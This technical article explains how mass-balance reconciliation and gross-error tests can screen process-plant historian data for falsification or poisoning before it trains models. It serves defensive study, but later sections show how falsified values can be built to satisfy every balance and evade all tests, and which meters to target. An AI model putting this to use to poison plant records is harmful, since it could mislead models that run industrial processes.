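# Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection as Screens for Falsified Training Data in Process Plants

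## How mass and energy balances check plant records

A process plant, such as a refinery, an ammonia works or a water treatment plant, moves material through pipes, tanks, reactors and columns, with meters at many points. The readings of those meters constrain one another. In steady operation, the mass flowing into a unit must equal the mass flowing out, so if the inlet and outlet meters disagree by more than their ordinary scatter, either a meter is wrong or material is going somewhere unmetered. The same holds for energy. A balance is an equation stating that the mass or energy entering a unit equals what leaves plus what accumulates, and the imbalance is the amount by which recorded values fail to satisfy it.

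Chemical engineers have developed two techniques based on mass and energy balances. Data reconciliation adjusts the measurements by the smallest weighted amount that makes them satisfy the balance equations. Gross error detection looks for errors too large or too systematic to be random noise. *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection* (Özyurt and Pike, 2004) credits a 1961 article by Kuehn and Davidson with the first solution of the steady-state reconciliation problem. According to Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation*, the oil company Amoco had the earliest published installation, and Exxon was the first company known to write a formal software package and apply it widely. The basic calculation has hardly changed since. *Data reconciliation details*, AVEVA's documentation for a current production-accounting package, describes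 the same constrained, weighted least-squares method.

The people who developed these methods were thinking of broken and drifting instruments. In 1961, nobody had much reason to ask whether the same arithmetic could also find falsified records. The question arises now because plants also train models on their stored measurements.

### From the historian to the training set

A historian is the database where a plant stores its time-stamped measurements. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and the equipment they affect, notes that both engineers and business analysts use historian data, so the historian commonly needs to be accessible from the corporate network. Lower-level historians often feed a plant-wide one. A reading may therefore pass through several machines and remain accessible to many accounts for years before anyone trains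 a model on it.

Soft sensors are the most familiar models that learn from such records. They estimate quantities a plant does not measure continuously, such as a concentration or a yield, from the ones it does. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), their estimates drift after changes of feedstock, maintenance work or a switch in control policy, and engineers then have to retrain them. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes two common routines: retraining every day or week, or retraining when a monitor detects drift, for instance through a sustained rise in prediction errors. The second routine starts retraining just when the incoming records have stopped agreeing with the model, which may be because the process has changed or because the records are wrong.

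Controllers can also learn from plant historians. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) includes a temperature controller for an industrial distillation column, which its developers pre-trained on historical operating data and then fine-tuned on the real plant. In a simulation study by Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, a controller learns to start up a polymerisation reactor from 100 logged start-ups, about 20,000 records, with no model of the process. It picks the action with the best predicted return, less a penalty for actions that the logged data support poorly. Without the penalty, 13 of 15 test start-ups failed, while none failed at the recommended setting. The controller thus relies on the historian to learn which actions worked well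 and where the plant has operated safely. Chan and colleagues used unfalsified records, but a falsified stretch could distort either.

Anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a plant departs from normal behaviour, are also vulnerable to bad training data. Many train only on normal data, so they learn to treat whatever is in the training set as normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed records of attacks into the supposedly normal training data of eleven detectors, using a public dataset from a water treatment testbed. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the clean data cut the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of one of the best detectors from 0.876 to about 0.398. Small random noise on stored values did little harm, though Ozbek and colleagues caution that this result does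 not show how the detectors would handle coordinated or persistent changes.

Government guidance now addresses the problem in general terms. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with seven partner bodies, tells operators to control who can modify the plant data that train their models and to guard against poisoning, intentional or not. It also tells them to keep refining their models with new plant data, and each refinement requires a new decision about which data to include.

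A plant usually accepts or rejects historian data in segments, each covering a set of measurements over a period, rather than one value at a time. A segment is falsified if someone has deliberately changed recorded values in it. If they did so to make a model trained on the data behave as they want, the change is called poisoning.

Falsifying a stored record leaves the plant's operation unchanged, whereas a faulty meter can alter it. Suppose a controller holds a feed at 100 tonnes per hour (t/h) using a meter that reads 5 t/h high. The true feed settles at 95 t/h, and the downstream meters show 95. If the meter is sound and someone edits the stored feed value afterwards, the downstream records still show the plant's normal flows. Faults also arise for reasons unrelated to the balances. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection* (Narasimhan and Jordache, 1999) lists miscalibration, wear,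 corrosion and electrical trouble among the ordinary causes. A person with write access, however, can change several records together and choose the new values to fit the balances.

### Readings, true values and balances

The standard notation starts from the statement that each reading is a true value plus an error:

y = x + e

Here y is the list of readings, taken at one moment or averaged over a period such as an hour, x is the list of true values, and e is the list of errors. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, assume that ordinary errors average zero and have a known covariance matrix Σ. When the errors are independent, Σ is a diagonal matrix of the meters' error variances. A gross error or a falsification gives e a nonzero average, and the equation is the same whether the offset came from a corroded sensor or an edited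 database.

For a network of streams in steady state, the balances take the form

Ax = 0

Each row of A represents a unit and each column a stream. An entry is 1 if the stream enters the unit, −1 if it leaves and 0 otherwise.

The example used throughout is a network with four streams. A feed F1 splits into F2 and F3, which rejoin as F4. The true flows are 100, 60, 40 and 100 t/h, and each stream has a meter with a standard deviation of 1 t/h. The matrix A has two rows:

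| Unit | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Splitter | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mixer | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Multiplying A by the readings y gives the imbalances. Since Ax = 0, the true flows drop out and Ay = Ae. The imbalances consist only of error, so an engineer can check a record without knowing the true flows. If meter 1 reads 105 t/h and the other three meters are exactly right, the imbalance is 5 t/h at the splitter and 0 at the mixer. Noise alone gives each imbalance a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 t/h, so a value of 5 t/h is suspicious. Statistical tests quantify how unlikely noise alone is to produce it.

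The check works because it uses evidence from outside the suspect record. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) states more generally that measurement correction cannot rely only on the channel being corrected.

Most plants need more than the equation flow in equals flow out. In ammonia synthesis, an example from Tamhane and Mah, one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen become two of ammonia, so the balance for each substance needs a term for what the reaction consumes or produces. A tank whose level is changing needs an accumulation term. Stanley's *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control* (1982) treats this term as another flow, calculated from the rate of change of the level and the tank's cross-section. Energy balances multiply flows by temperatures, which makes the equations nonlinear, and engineers usually solve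 them by repeated linear approximation. An energy balance does not always add a check on the flows. At a simple splitter, for example, all three streams have the same temperature, so the energy balance is just the mass balance times a constant.

### Which records a balance can check

Plants do not measure everything, and which records a balance can test depends on which measurements are missing. Stanley calls a quantity observable if the available measurements and the model are enough to estimate it, and a measurement redundant if its quantity would still be observable without it. All four meters in the example are redundant, since any flow can be calculated from the other three.

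If meter 3 is removed, the flow F3 is still observable, as F1 − F2. But the two balances now share an unknown, and adding them to eliminate it leaves a single equation, F1 = F4. Tamhane and Mah describe the same step as merging the two units that an unmeasured stream joins. Meters 1 and 4 still check each other, but nothing checks meter 2. If someone changes its record from 60 to 75, the calculated F3 falls from 40 to 25 and no imbalance appears. Stanley gives a four-stream example with the same outcome and warns against judging redundancy by counting equations and meters.

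Removing meter 2 as well makes both branch flows unobservable, and only their sum is known. Tamhane and Mah state that, in general, the measurements determine every unmeasured flow if and only if the unmeasured streams form no closed loop.

Full redundancy is still no guarantee, because some combinations of false values satisfy every balance.

### Reconciling the example

Reconciliation looks for estimates x̂ that satisfy the balances and lie as close as possible to the readings. "Close" means the smallest sum of squared adjustments, each divided by the variance of its meter, so that a poor meter's value moves more readily than a good one's. In symbols, it minimises (y − x̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − x̂) subject to Ax̂ = 0. The solution is

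x̂ = y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ay

and it is easiest to read from the right. Ay is the list of imbalances. The inverse matrix scales them by the noise to expect in them, allowing for the meters that two balances share. ΣAᵀ then turns the result into an adjustment for each meter.

With meter 1 at 105 and every standard deviation equal to 1, Σ is the identity matrix. AAᵀ has the rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and its inverse is one fifth of the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). Multiplying this inverse by the imbalances (5, 0) gives (3, 2). Multiplying Aᵀ by that result gives (3, −1, −1, −2), the amounts to subtract from the four readings. The reconciled flows are 102, 61, 41 and 102 t/h, which balance exactly at both units.

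Reconciliation makes honest records with random noise more accurate. The standard deviation of the error falls from 1 t/h to about 0.63 t/h for F1 and F4, and to about 0.77 t/h for F2 and F3. On a larger problem with 32 units and 61 streams, Greg Stanley and Associates report that reconciliation cut the total absolute error by 42 to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters.

### How a false value spreads

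Reconciliation removes 3 t/h of the 5 t/h error in the record of 105, but it also moves three correct readings away from their true values, F4 by 2 t/h and each branch by 1 t/h. Özyurt and Pike call this smearing and note that a single gross error is enough to cause it in weighted least squares.

Smearing occurs because reconciliation minimizes the sum of squared adjustments. Restoring the true flows would take one adjustment of 5, for a sum of 25, whereas adjustments of 3, 1, 1 and 2 give a sum of only 15. The solution with the smaller sum would be the better estimate if the errors were independent random noise, because several small errors would then be more probable than one large one, but a falsified value violates that assumption.

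The size of an adjustment also doesn't reliably show which reading is false. In the example, the false reading gets the largest adjustment, but it might not if meter 1 were considered the best meter in the network, with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h instead of 1.

| Stream | True flow | Record | Reconciled, all meters at 1 t/h | Reconciled, meter 1 at 0.5 t/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 100 | 105 | 102 | 103.6 |
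| F2 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 61.8 |
| F3 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 41.8 |
| F4 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 103.6 |

Reconciliation now adjusts meter 4 the most, although it was right, and meter 1 the least, although it was wrong. Stanley calls it a popular misconception that the sizes of the adjustments reveal the source of an error. Someone choosing which record to falsify has reason to pick a meter with a narrow stated tolerance, because reconciliation will adjust the other readings towards agreement with it.

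A model trained on the reconciled flows would therefore learn from four wrong values instead of one. In the equal-variance case, the total absolute error rises from 5 to 6 t/h but the sum of squared errors falls from 25 to 10, so whether the data are better or worse depends on which errors the model is sensitive to. Reconciliation also removes the 5 t/h imbalance that was evidence of the error. A balance check on the reconciled flows will find nothing wrong, which is a good reason to keep the raw values and screen those. Greg Stanley and Associates warn that reconciled estimates can be worse than the raw data when gross errors remain, and say that detection generally comes before the final estimates.

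Screening data therefore requires less than correcting it. Engineers screening a segment only have to decide whether it is fit to train on, and they can reject it without knowing the true flows. To correct it, they would have to estimate every flow, which requires some judgment about which readings to believe.

Some methods try to limit the effect of large errors and correct the data in one step. Özyurt and Pike replace the squared penalty with functions that give large errors less influence. A simpler penalty of this kind, the absolute size of each adjustment, recovers the true flows in the equal-variance example. Changing meter 1 by 5 gives a penalty of 5, while the smeared adjustments give 7, and the minimum lies at 100, 60, 40 and 100. This result depends on there being only one false value.

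### Detection, identification and intent

An imbalance of 5 t/h in a plant segment indicates a problem, but it does not establish which record is wrong or whether the error was deliberate.

The same four records, 105, 60, 40 and 100 t/h, would also appear if the true flows were 105, 65, 40 and 105 t/h and someone lowered the records of F2 and F4 by 5 t/h each. The imbalances are still 5 and 0. Reconciliation with a penalty on absolute adjustments still gives 100, 60, 40 and 100, but it now changes the correct feed record to match the two falsified ones. Detection works equally well in both cases. Identifying the wrong meters, however, depends on favoring the explanation with the fewest of them, which is sensible for independent faults but much weaker against a person who can edit as many records as they like.

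Mass balances sometimes cannot show which meter has a false value, even when only one does. If either branch meter reads 5 t/h too high, the imbalances are −5 at the splitter and 5 at the mixer. Tamhane and Mah prove that their test for locating errors cannot separate two meters whose columns are proportional in the balance matrix that remains after unmeasured streams are eliminated. The columns for F2 and F3 are identical. Their remedy is to add balances in which the two streams have different coefficients, and an energy balance can meet this requirement. If a heater warms F2 to 80 °C while F3 stays at 30 °C, the mixed stream is at 60 °C. With equal heat capacities, flow times temperature balances at the mixer, since 60 × 80 + 40 × 30 = 100 × 60. Recording F2 as 65 creates an excess of 400 in these units, while recording F3 as 45 creates an excess of 150. The energy imbalance therefore distinguishes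 the two cases, provided the temperature records have not been falsified.

A screen doesn't need to identify which measurements are wrong if the plant is willing to discard the whole segment. This also discards good data, which may include records of the rare start-ups and upsets that a learned controller most needs.

Intent is even harder to establish, because the balance equations contain no variable that separates tampering from other causes. The record of 105 with 100 downstream could come from a miscalibrated meter, an edit, or a real feed of 105 with 5 t/h leaking out at the splitter. Ozbek and colleagues similarly note that historian compromise and an innocent preprocessing fault can both alter normal stored records without changing their number. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from outside the balances. In a worked example of a maintenance model for a generator, CISA and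 ASD's ACSC require a log of every access to the aggregated data and every change to it. Such a log might show which account rewrote the feed values and when, which reconciling the four flows could not.

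## How the tests find faulty instruments

When meter 1 reads 105 t/h, the example network has imbalances of 5 t/h at the splitter and 0 at the mixer. Statistical tests compare these imbalances with what ordinary noise would produce. Engineers can test the whole network, each balance, or each meter, and a more general test covers any fault whose effect on the balances they can write down.

All these tests start from the list of imbalances, w = Ay. If the meters have only ordinary noise with covariance matrix Σ, each imbalance averages zero, and the list has covariance matrix V = AΣAᵀ. In the example, V has the rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3). The variances are 3 because each balance involves three meters. The covariance is −2 because the two branch flows leave the splitter and enter the mixer, so noise in their meters pushes the imbalances in opposite directions.

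### Testing the whole network

The global test combines the imbalances into one number:

χ² = wᵀV⁻¹w

If the noise is normally distributed and there are no gross errors, this number follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent balances left after eliminating unmeasured streams. An engineer chooses a false-alarm rate, often 5%, and rejects the record if χ² is above the limit that noise alone would exceed at that rate. For two balances and a 5% rate, the limit is 5.99. The example gives 15, which noise alone would reach about once in 1,800 readings. Tamhane and Mah point out that the calculation needs only the imbalances, so a plant can run it without reconciling the data.

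The matrix V⁻¹ gives some patterns of imbalance more weight than others. Imbalances of 5 and 5 give a statistic of 50, while imbalances of 5 and −5 give only 10, because noise in a branch meter tends to produce imbalances of opposite sign.

Principal-component versions of the test replace the imbalances with combinations whose noise is uncorrelated. In the example, these combinations are the sum of the two imbalances, which equals F1 − F4, and their difference. The sum contributes 12.5 to the statistic and the difference 2.5, so most of the evidence comes from the disagreement between the meters at the two ends. Engineers without a reliable set of balance equations can estimate the relations by principal-component analysis of past readings. A falsification that ran through all of those readings would then become part of the normal baseline.

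The global test has a similar weakness even when the equations are exact, because engineers have to supply Σ, and they usually estimate it from a baseline period whose records they take to be honest. If the estimated standard deviation of every meter were twice its true value, the statistic would fall from 15 to 3.75 and the record would pass.

### Testing each balance and each meter

The nodal test divides each imbalance by its own standard deviation:

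zᵢ = |wᵢ| / √Vᵢᵢ

Running several tests at once raises the chance that noise alone will push at least one statistic over its limit, so the limit must rise with the number of tests. For m statistics and an overall false-alarm rate α, Tamhane and Mah use the upper ½{1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)} point of the standard normal distribution. With two balances and α = 5%, the limit is 2.24. The splitter scores 2.89, which is above the limit, and the mixer scores 0.

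The nodal test therefore points to the splitter, where the cause could be any of three meters or a leak. Since the mixer balances, an engineer would probably rule out the branch meters and suspect meter 1 or a leak. That inference depends on the assumption that no two errors cancel at the mixer, which is why Tamhane and Mah recommend using the nodal test only as a supplement.

Mah and Tamhane's measurement test, from 1982, works on the meters directly. Writing aᵢ for the column of A that belongs to meter i, the statistic is

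zᵢ = |aᵢᵀV⁻¹w| / √(aᵢᵀV⁻¹aᵢ)

When the meters' errors are independent, each meter's test statistic is the size of its reconciliation adjustment divided by that adjustment's standard deviation. In the example, the adjustments of 3, 1, 1 and 2 t/h give statistics of 3.87, 1.58, 1.58 and 2.58. Meters 2 and 3 always have the same statistic, so only three are distinct and the 5% limit is 2.39. Meters 1 and 4 both exceed this limit, although meter 4 was right, because the single false value moved the reconciled flow at meter 4 too far from its correct reading.

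Dividing by the standard deviation corrects one fault of the raw adjustments, which is that the largest may not belong to the faulty meter. If meter 1, which gives the false reading, has a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h, reconciliation adjusts it least and meter 4 most. Meter 1 still ranks first in the measurement test, with a score of 5.22 against 4.02 for meter 4. When there is one gross error and no noise, no other meter can score higher than the faulty one. However, the branch meters now score 2.70 and all four meters exceed the limit, so discarding every flagged reading would leave none.

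### Comparing explanations

For each candidate fault, the generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the size that best fits the imbalances and calculates how much including the fault improves the fit, measured by the fall in χ². For a bias on a single meter, the fall equals the square of the measurement-test statistic, so the example gives 15 for meter 1, 6.67 for meter 4 and 2.5 for each branch meter. Under noise alone, each fall follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The engineer accepts the fault with the largest fall if that fall is above a limit, 5.70 in this example, which is adjusted for the number of distinct candidates.

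The test also estimates the size of each fault. A bias of 5 t/h on meter 1 accounts for the whole statistic of 15. The best-fitting bias on meter 4, −3.3 t/h, leaves 8.33 of it unexplained, which is above the limit of 3.84 for the one remaining degree of freedom, so meter 4 cannot be the only faulty meter.

The same method also covers leaks, but a 5 t/h leak at the splitter scores 15, the same as a false feed reading, so the test cannot tell the two apart.

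### Two cases where the tests disagree

Tamhane and Mah apply the global, nodal and measurement tests to a unit with two inlets and two outlets, using data from Ripps (1965). Each stream contains three substances in proportions assumed to be known exactly, which gives three balances on four flow readings. The global statistic is 8.455, which exceeds its limit of 7.815. The measurement statistics are 1.08, 2.73, 2.62 and 0.13 against a limit of 2.491, which points to the second and third meters, one on an inlet and the other on an outlet. The nodal statistics are only 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26, so the nodal test detects no error. Tamhane and Mah attribute this to the errors in the two suspect meters nearly canceling in the balances.

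Tamhane and Mah then remove readings to see which removals bring the global statistic within its limit. Removing the second reading lowers it to 0.964 and removing the third lowers it to 1.570, while removing the first or the fourth leaves it above 7. A single bad meter, either the second or the third, could therefore explain the data. Removing pairs is less conclusive, because five of the six pairs give an acceptable result. The best fit comes from removing the first and third readings, although there is no other evidence that the first is faulty. Choosing the set of readings whose removal gives the best fit can therefore flag a sound meter as faulty, and Tamhane and Mah leave the final decision to the process engineer.

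Their other case is an ammonia plant, using data from Crowe, Campos and Hrymak (1983). Nitrogen, hydrogen and a little argon mix with recycled gas and enter a reactor. A separator takes out the ammonia, and a splitter purges about 2% of the remaining gas and recycles the rest. There are 17 equations and 13 unmeasured quantities, which leaves four equations to check eight measured flows.

The global statistic is 15.78, above the 5% limit of 9.49. Three meters have scores above the limit of the measurement test: the nitrogen feed at 3.18, and the hydrogen feed and the hydrogen leaving the separator at 3.92 each. The two hydrogen scores are identical because both readings appear in only one of the four remaining equations, the overall hydrogen balance. Removing either reading lowers the global statistic to 0.29.

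Tamhane and Mah conclude from the reconciled flows that the hydrogen feed reading is the bad one, though they keep some suspicion of the nitrogen feed. If the hydrogen reading is wrong, the feed was about 98 mol/s instead of the recorded 89, and 98 is close to three times the nitrogen feed of 33, as the reaction requires. If the separator reading is wrong, the flow there was −273 mol/s instead of 205, and a negative flow is impossible. The figure is so extreme because only the purged 2% of that stream counts in the overall balance, so the separator flow must change by 478 mol/s to have the same effect as a change of 9 mol/s in the feed. Ruling out negative flows would not have helped if the feed reading had been less than about 4 mol/s too low, because the reconciled separator flow would then have been positive.

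Tamhane and Mah also drop the three equations stating that the purge takes the same fraction of each gas. That leaves only one equation to check the readings, the global statistic falls to 0.08, and every test passes. The only sign of trouble is a reconciled hydrogen flow of about −4 mol/s in the purge. A bad record that fails a screen with more balances can therefore pass one with too few.

### When two meters always tie

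The hydrogen meters tie, as the branch meters F2 and F3 do, because their columns are proportional in C, the balance matrix left after eliminating the unmeasured streams. Tamhane and Mah prove that two meters can tie on every possible set of readings only if their columns are proportional, whatever the noise covariance.

The condition applies to the columns of C, and the columns of the original matrix can be misleading. In the ammonia plant, the two hydrogen columns become proportional only after the unmeasured flows are eliminated, so an engineer who checks only the full set of equations would wrongly expect to tell the meters apart.

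With a single balance, each meter's column is just one number, so all the meters get the same score. If Tamhane and Mah's four-stream unit had only its total mass balance, every meter would score 0.625. The errors would be too small to notice, and the identical scores would make them impossible to locate. The balances on individual substances reveal them.

### How often the tests succeed

In 1985, Iordache, Mah and Tamhane used computer simulations to study the power of the measurement test, or how often it detects a real error. According to Tamhane and Mah, the simulations varied the error's size and location, the meters' standard deviations, the size of the network, and how close the columns of the balance matrix were to being proportional.

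For a network as small as the example, detection rates can be calculated exactly instead of simulated. The global test's detection rate depends only on the number of balances and the noncentrality, which is the value χ² would have without noise. An error of b t/h on meter 1 or 4 gives a noncentrality of 0.6b², and the same error on meter 2 or 3 gives 0.4b². At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting the error from one set of readings is as follows.

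| Size of error (t/h) | On meter 1 or 4 | On meter 2 or 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 38% |
| 5 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | over 99% | 98% |

Since each meter has a standard deviation of 1 t/h, the first column also gives the error in standard deviations. An error of three standard deviations goes undetected about half the time or more. Errors on the branch meters are harder to detect because the rest of the network constrains a branch flow less tightly than it constrains F1 or F4. If the rest of the network provides no check on a meter, its column in C is zero, and no error on that meter can be detected, however large.

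A test that detects an error may not identify the faulty meter. When meter 1 reads 5 t/h high and all four meters have ordinary noise, the measurement test flags meter 1 about 93% of the time, but it also flags meter 4 about 58% of the time and the branch meters about 21%. Choosing only the meter with the highest score works better, since that is meter 1 in about 93% of cases.

### Several false readings at once

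These rates apply when only one meter is faulty. A second faulty meter can hide the first or make working meters look faulty. The table below gives the noise-free statistics when one or two readings in the example are 5 t/h too high.

| False readings | Records F1 to F4 (t/h) | Global statistic | Meter 1 | Meters 2 and 3 | Meter 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 | 105, 60, 40, 100 | 15 | 3.87 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
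| F1 and F2 | 105, 65, 40, 100 | 15 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 3.87 |
| F1 and F4 | 105, 60, 40, 105 | 10 | 1.29 | 3.16 | 1.29 |

When F1 and F2 are both false, meter 4 gets the highest score even though its reading is correct. The records of 105, 65 and 40 t/h balance at the splitter, so meter 4 appears to read 5 t/h too low.

In the last row, a second false reading reduces the global statistic from 15 to 10 and the detection rate from 94% to 82%, an effect engineers call masking. Without noise, both false meters score well below the limit and the two accurate branch meters score above it. With noise, each false meter is flagged about 14% of the time and the accurate pair about 78%.

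A common way to handle several errors is to remove the most suspicious reading, repeat the tests, and continue until the record passes. Applied to the last row, this procedure removes one of the branch readings, say F2. The only remaining check is F1 = F4, which passes because both read 105. The procedure therefore stops after discarding a true reading and keeping both false ones. It then calculates the missing flow as 65 t/h, which makes the record consistent but wrong. This correction leaves the training data worse than before. The original alarm would have been enough to reject the segment.

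Tamhane and Mah note that, with p independent balances, such a search can remove at most p − 1 readings and still leave something to test. The example has two balances, so no procedure based on them can remove two suspect readings and then check whether the rest agree.

### What a long segment adds

So far each test has used one set of readings, but a segment of training data may contain thousands. Averaging them reduces the noise but leaves a constant bias unchanged. Averaging N independent readings from each meter divides the variance by N, so the noncentrality grows in proportion to N. The balances still apply to the averages even if the flows vary, as long as nothing accumulates inside the units.

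Suppose meter 1 reads 0.5 t/h too high, half the standard deviation of its noise. The noncentrality for N readings is N × 0.6 × 0.5², or 0.15N. To detect a bias with 90% probability at the 5% level, a test on two balances needs a noncentrality of 12.65, or about 85 readings. The detection rate is 6% with one reading, barely above the false-alarm rate. It rises to 38% with 24 hourly averages and exceeds 99% with a week of them. Detecting the same bias on a branch meter with 90% probability takes about 127 readings.

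These figures assume that the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. Tamhane and Mah say that plants typically record data every one to five minutes and that consecutive readings are generally correlated. They list the problems this causes in estimating Σ and in averaging readings as open questions at the time.

In a simple model, the noise in each reading has correlation ρ with the noise in the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps. The number of readings needed then grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). For a correlation of 0.5, the 85 readings become about 250, and for 0.9 they become about 1,600. If an engineer ignores the correlation, the test raises too many false alarms. On long segments, a nominal 5% test would reject about 37% of honest segments at ρ = 0.5 and about 85% at ρ = 0.9.

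Averaging also makes small unintentional faults detectable. A miscalibration of 0.2 t/h on meter 1 hardly matters to most users of the data, but with 1,000 independent readings the global test would detect it more than 99% of the time. The test checks whether the errors average exactly zero, and few real meters would meet that standard over a long enough period. A plant therefore has to decide how large a bias it will tolerate before it can use the extra sensitivity.

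A long segment can also hide a brief change. If someone raises the record of F1 by 5 t/h for 10 hours in a segment of 1,000 hourly readings, the average rises by only 0.05 t/h, and a test on the whole segment has about an 18% chance of detecting the change. A test on those 10 hours alone would almost certainly detect it. Testing at several lengths can catch both brief and lasting changes, but each test then needs a higher limit.

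### Robust methods and persistent errors

Robust methods, which limit the influence of large errors during reconciliation, also change what counts as a gross error. A method's breakdown point is a useful measure of its robustness. It is roughly the largest share of bad readings the method can tolerate before its estimates become meaningless. Özyurt and Pike put the breakdown point of weighted least squares close to zero.

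The limit depends heavily on the choice of error model. Özyurt and Pike calculate the size beyond which an error would occur less than 3% of the time. It is 2.16 standard deviations for normal noise, 4.2 in standard units for the logistic distribution and 21 for the Cauchy distribution, which treats very large errors as fairly common. A screen that used the Cauchy limit directly would accept very large falsifications as random error. Özyurt and Pike also derive limits from the point where a robust method starts to discount a reading, and these don't rely on the assumed distribution.

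Robust methods work best when bad readings are scattered in time. In *Classification of Systematic Measurement Errors Within the Framework of Robust Data Reconciliation*, Llanos, Sánchez and Maronna (2017) simulated a network of four units and seven streams 10,000 times, reconciling the data over a moving window of 20 readings. In one version, each reading had a 5% chance of an isolated error of ten standard deviations. In another, about as many readings were bad, but they came in runs of 100, with either a constant bias of six standard deviations or a steadily growing drift.

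The mean squared error of the estimates, in units of the meters' variance, was 0.031 with noise alone, about 0.036 with isolated errors and about 0.51 with persistent errors. The Huber, correntropy and Welsch estimators, all robust alternatives to least squares, gave nearly identical results. They can limit the effect of an isolated error because the other readings in its window are sound, but a persistent error soon fills the window. Llanos and colleagues therefore test for persistent errors separately and fit a line to the recent readings to distinguish a bias from a drift. A falsified segment is more likely to resemble the persistent errors, since a lasting change to a few values gives a model a consistent pattern to learn.

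### The assumption of few, independent errors

Locating an error means preferring explanations with few faulty meters, and the odds strongly support that preference when faults are accidental. Suppose each meter in the example has a 1% chance of being faulty in a given week, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one is faulty is about 3.9%, and the chance that two or more are is about 0.06%. For the records 105, 60, 40 and 105, a fault in one branch meter is about 99 times as likely as faults in both meters 1 and 4. The second explanation is even less likely than that ratio implies, because the two faults would also have to be the same size.

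Those odds do not apply to someone editing the historian, who can often change F1 and F4 in the same session and make the two changes the same size on purpose.

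## Falsifications that satisfy every balance

Raising the recorded values of F1 and F4 by 5 t/h each creates imbalances, because the branch flows still add up to 100 t/h. But moving 10 t/h from one branch record to the other, so that F2 reads 70 t/h and F3 reads 30 instead of the unaltered 60 and 40, keeps the splitter and the mixer balanced at 100 t/h in and 100 t/h out.

This is a balance-consistent falsification, meaning a set of false values that satisfies every balance checked. The security literature calls it a stealthy or unobservable false data injection. The proof that no test based on imbalances can detect one is short. Let a be the list of amounts someone adds to the readings y. The imbalances of the falsified record are

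A(y + a) = Ay + Aa

If Aa = 0, the balance residuals equal Ay, the values they would have had without the falsification. In the example, a is (0, 10, −10, 0), and its product with each row of A is zero.

A falsification that satisfies every balance leaves Ay, including its noise, unchanged. The global, nodal, measurement, likelihood-ratio and principal-component tests are all calculated from Ay, so each gives the same value as it would without the falsification. Averaging over a longer segment doesn't help, because the falsification contributes zero noncentrality however many readings the plant averages. The size of the falsification doesn't matter either, unless it makes a recorded flow negative or larger than the pipe can carry.

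Reconciliation removes none of a falsification a that satisfies every balance (Aa = 0). The reconciled flows are y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ay, so adding a to y changes the first term by a and does not change the second. Robust reconciliation fails in the same way, because the same adjustments still produce flows that balance and give the same objective value.

The false readings are the same as those the plant would have produced without falsification if its true flows had been 100, 70, 30 and 100 t/h, with the same noise. Any test that uses only the readings and the balances therefore rejects the falsified segment exactly as often as it would reject a genuine segment recorded at those flows.

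### Partly hidden falsifications

Most falsifications have a part that violates the balances and a part that satisfies them. When meter 1 alone reads 5 t/h high, the error (5, 0, 0, 0) is the sum of (3, −1, −1, −2) and (2, 1, 1, 2). Reconciliation removes the first part, whose squares add up to 15, the value of the global statistic. The second part satisfies both balances, so it stays in the reconciled flows as smearing.

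Raising F1 and F4 together gives an error of (5, 0, 0, 5), which splits into a visible part of (1, −2, −2, 1) and a hidden part of (4, 2, 2, 4). The total error's sum of squares rises from 25 to 50, but the visible part contributes only 10 of that 50. This larger hidden share caused the masking in the earlier example.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for a linearised power grid. A falsification changes the weighted sum of squared residuals by the squared size of its visible part, plus a term that depends on the noise already present and averages to zero. A falsification with no visible part therefore leaves the sum unchanged.

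In the four-stream network, every fully hidden falsification has the form (p + q, p, q, p + q). A falsifier can choose any changes p and q to the two branch records, provided that the F1 and F4 records each change by p + q.

### Equivalent errors in plants and false data in grids

Chemical engineers found this limit while trying to locate faulty meters. Bagajewicz and Jiang published it in 1998 as a theory of equivalent sets of gross errors. Two sets of errors are equivalent when they have the same effect in data reconciliation, so they are theoretically indistinguishable (Bagajewicz, *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade. Overview and Challenges*).

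His example has six metered streams and three units. Streams S2, S4 and S5 form a loop, and their meters read 18, 4 and 7. The other three readings are correct. Any of three pairs of faulty meters would explain these readings equally well.

| Supposed errors | Corrected S2 | Corrected S4 | Corrected S5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S4 reads 2 low, S5 reads 1 high | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| S2 reads 1 low, S4 reads 3 low | 19 | 7 | 7 |
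| S2 reads 2 high, S5 reads 3 high | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The corrected flows in any two rows differ by the same amount in all three streams. This difference is a flow circulating around the loop. It satisfies every balance because the same amount enters and leaves each unit. Two sets of errors are equivalent exactly when their difference a satisfies Aa = 0, so raising all three records by 1 is equivalent to having no error.

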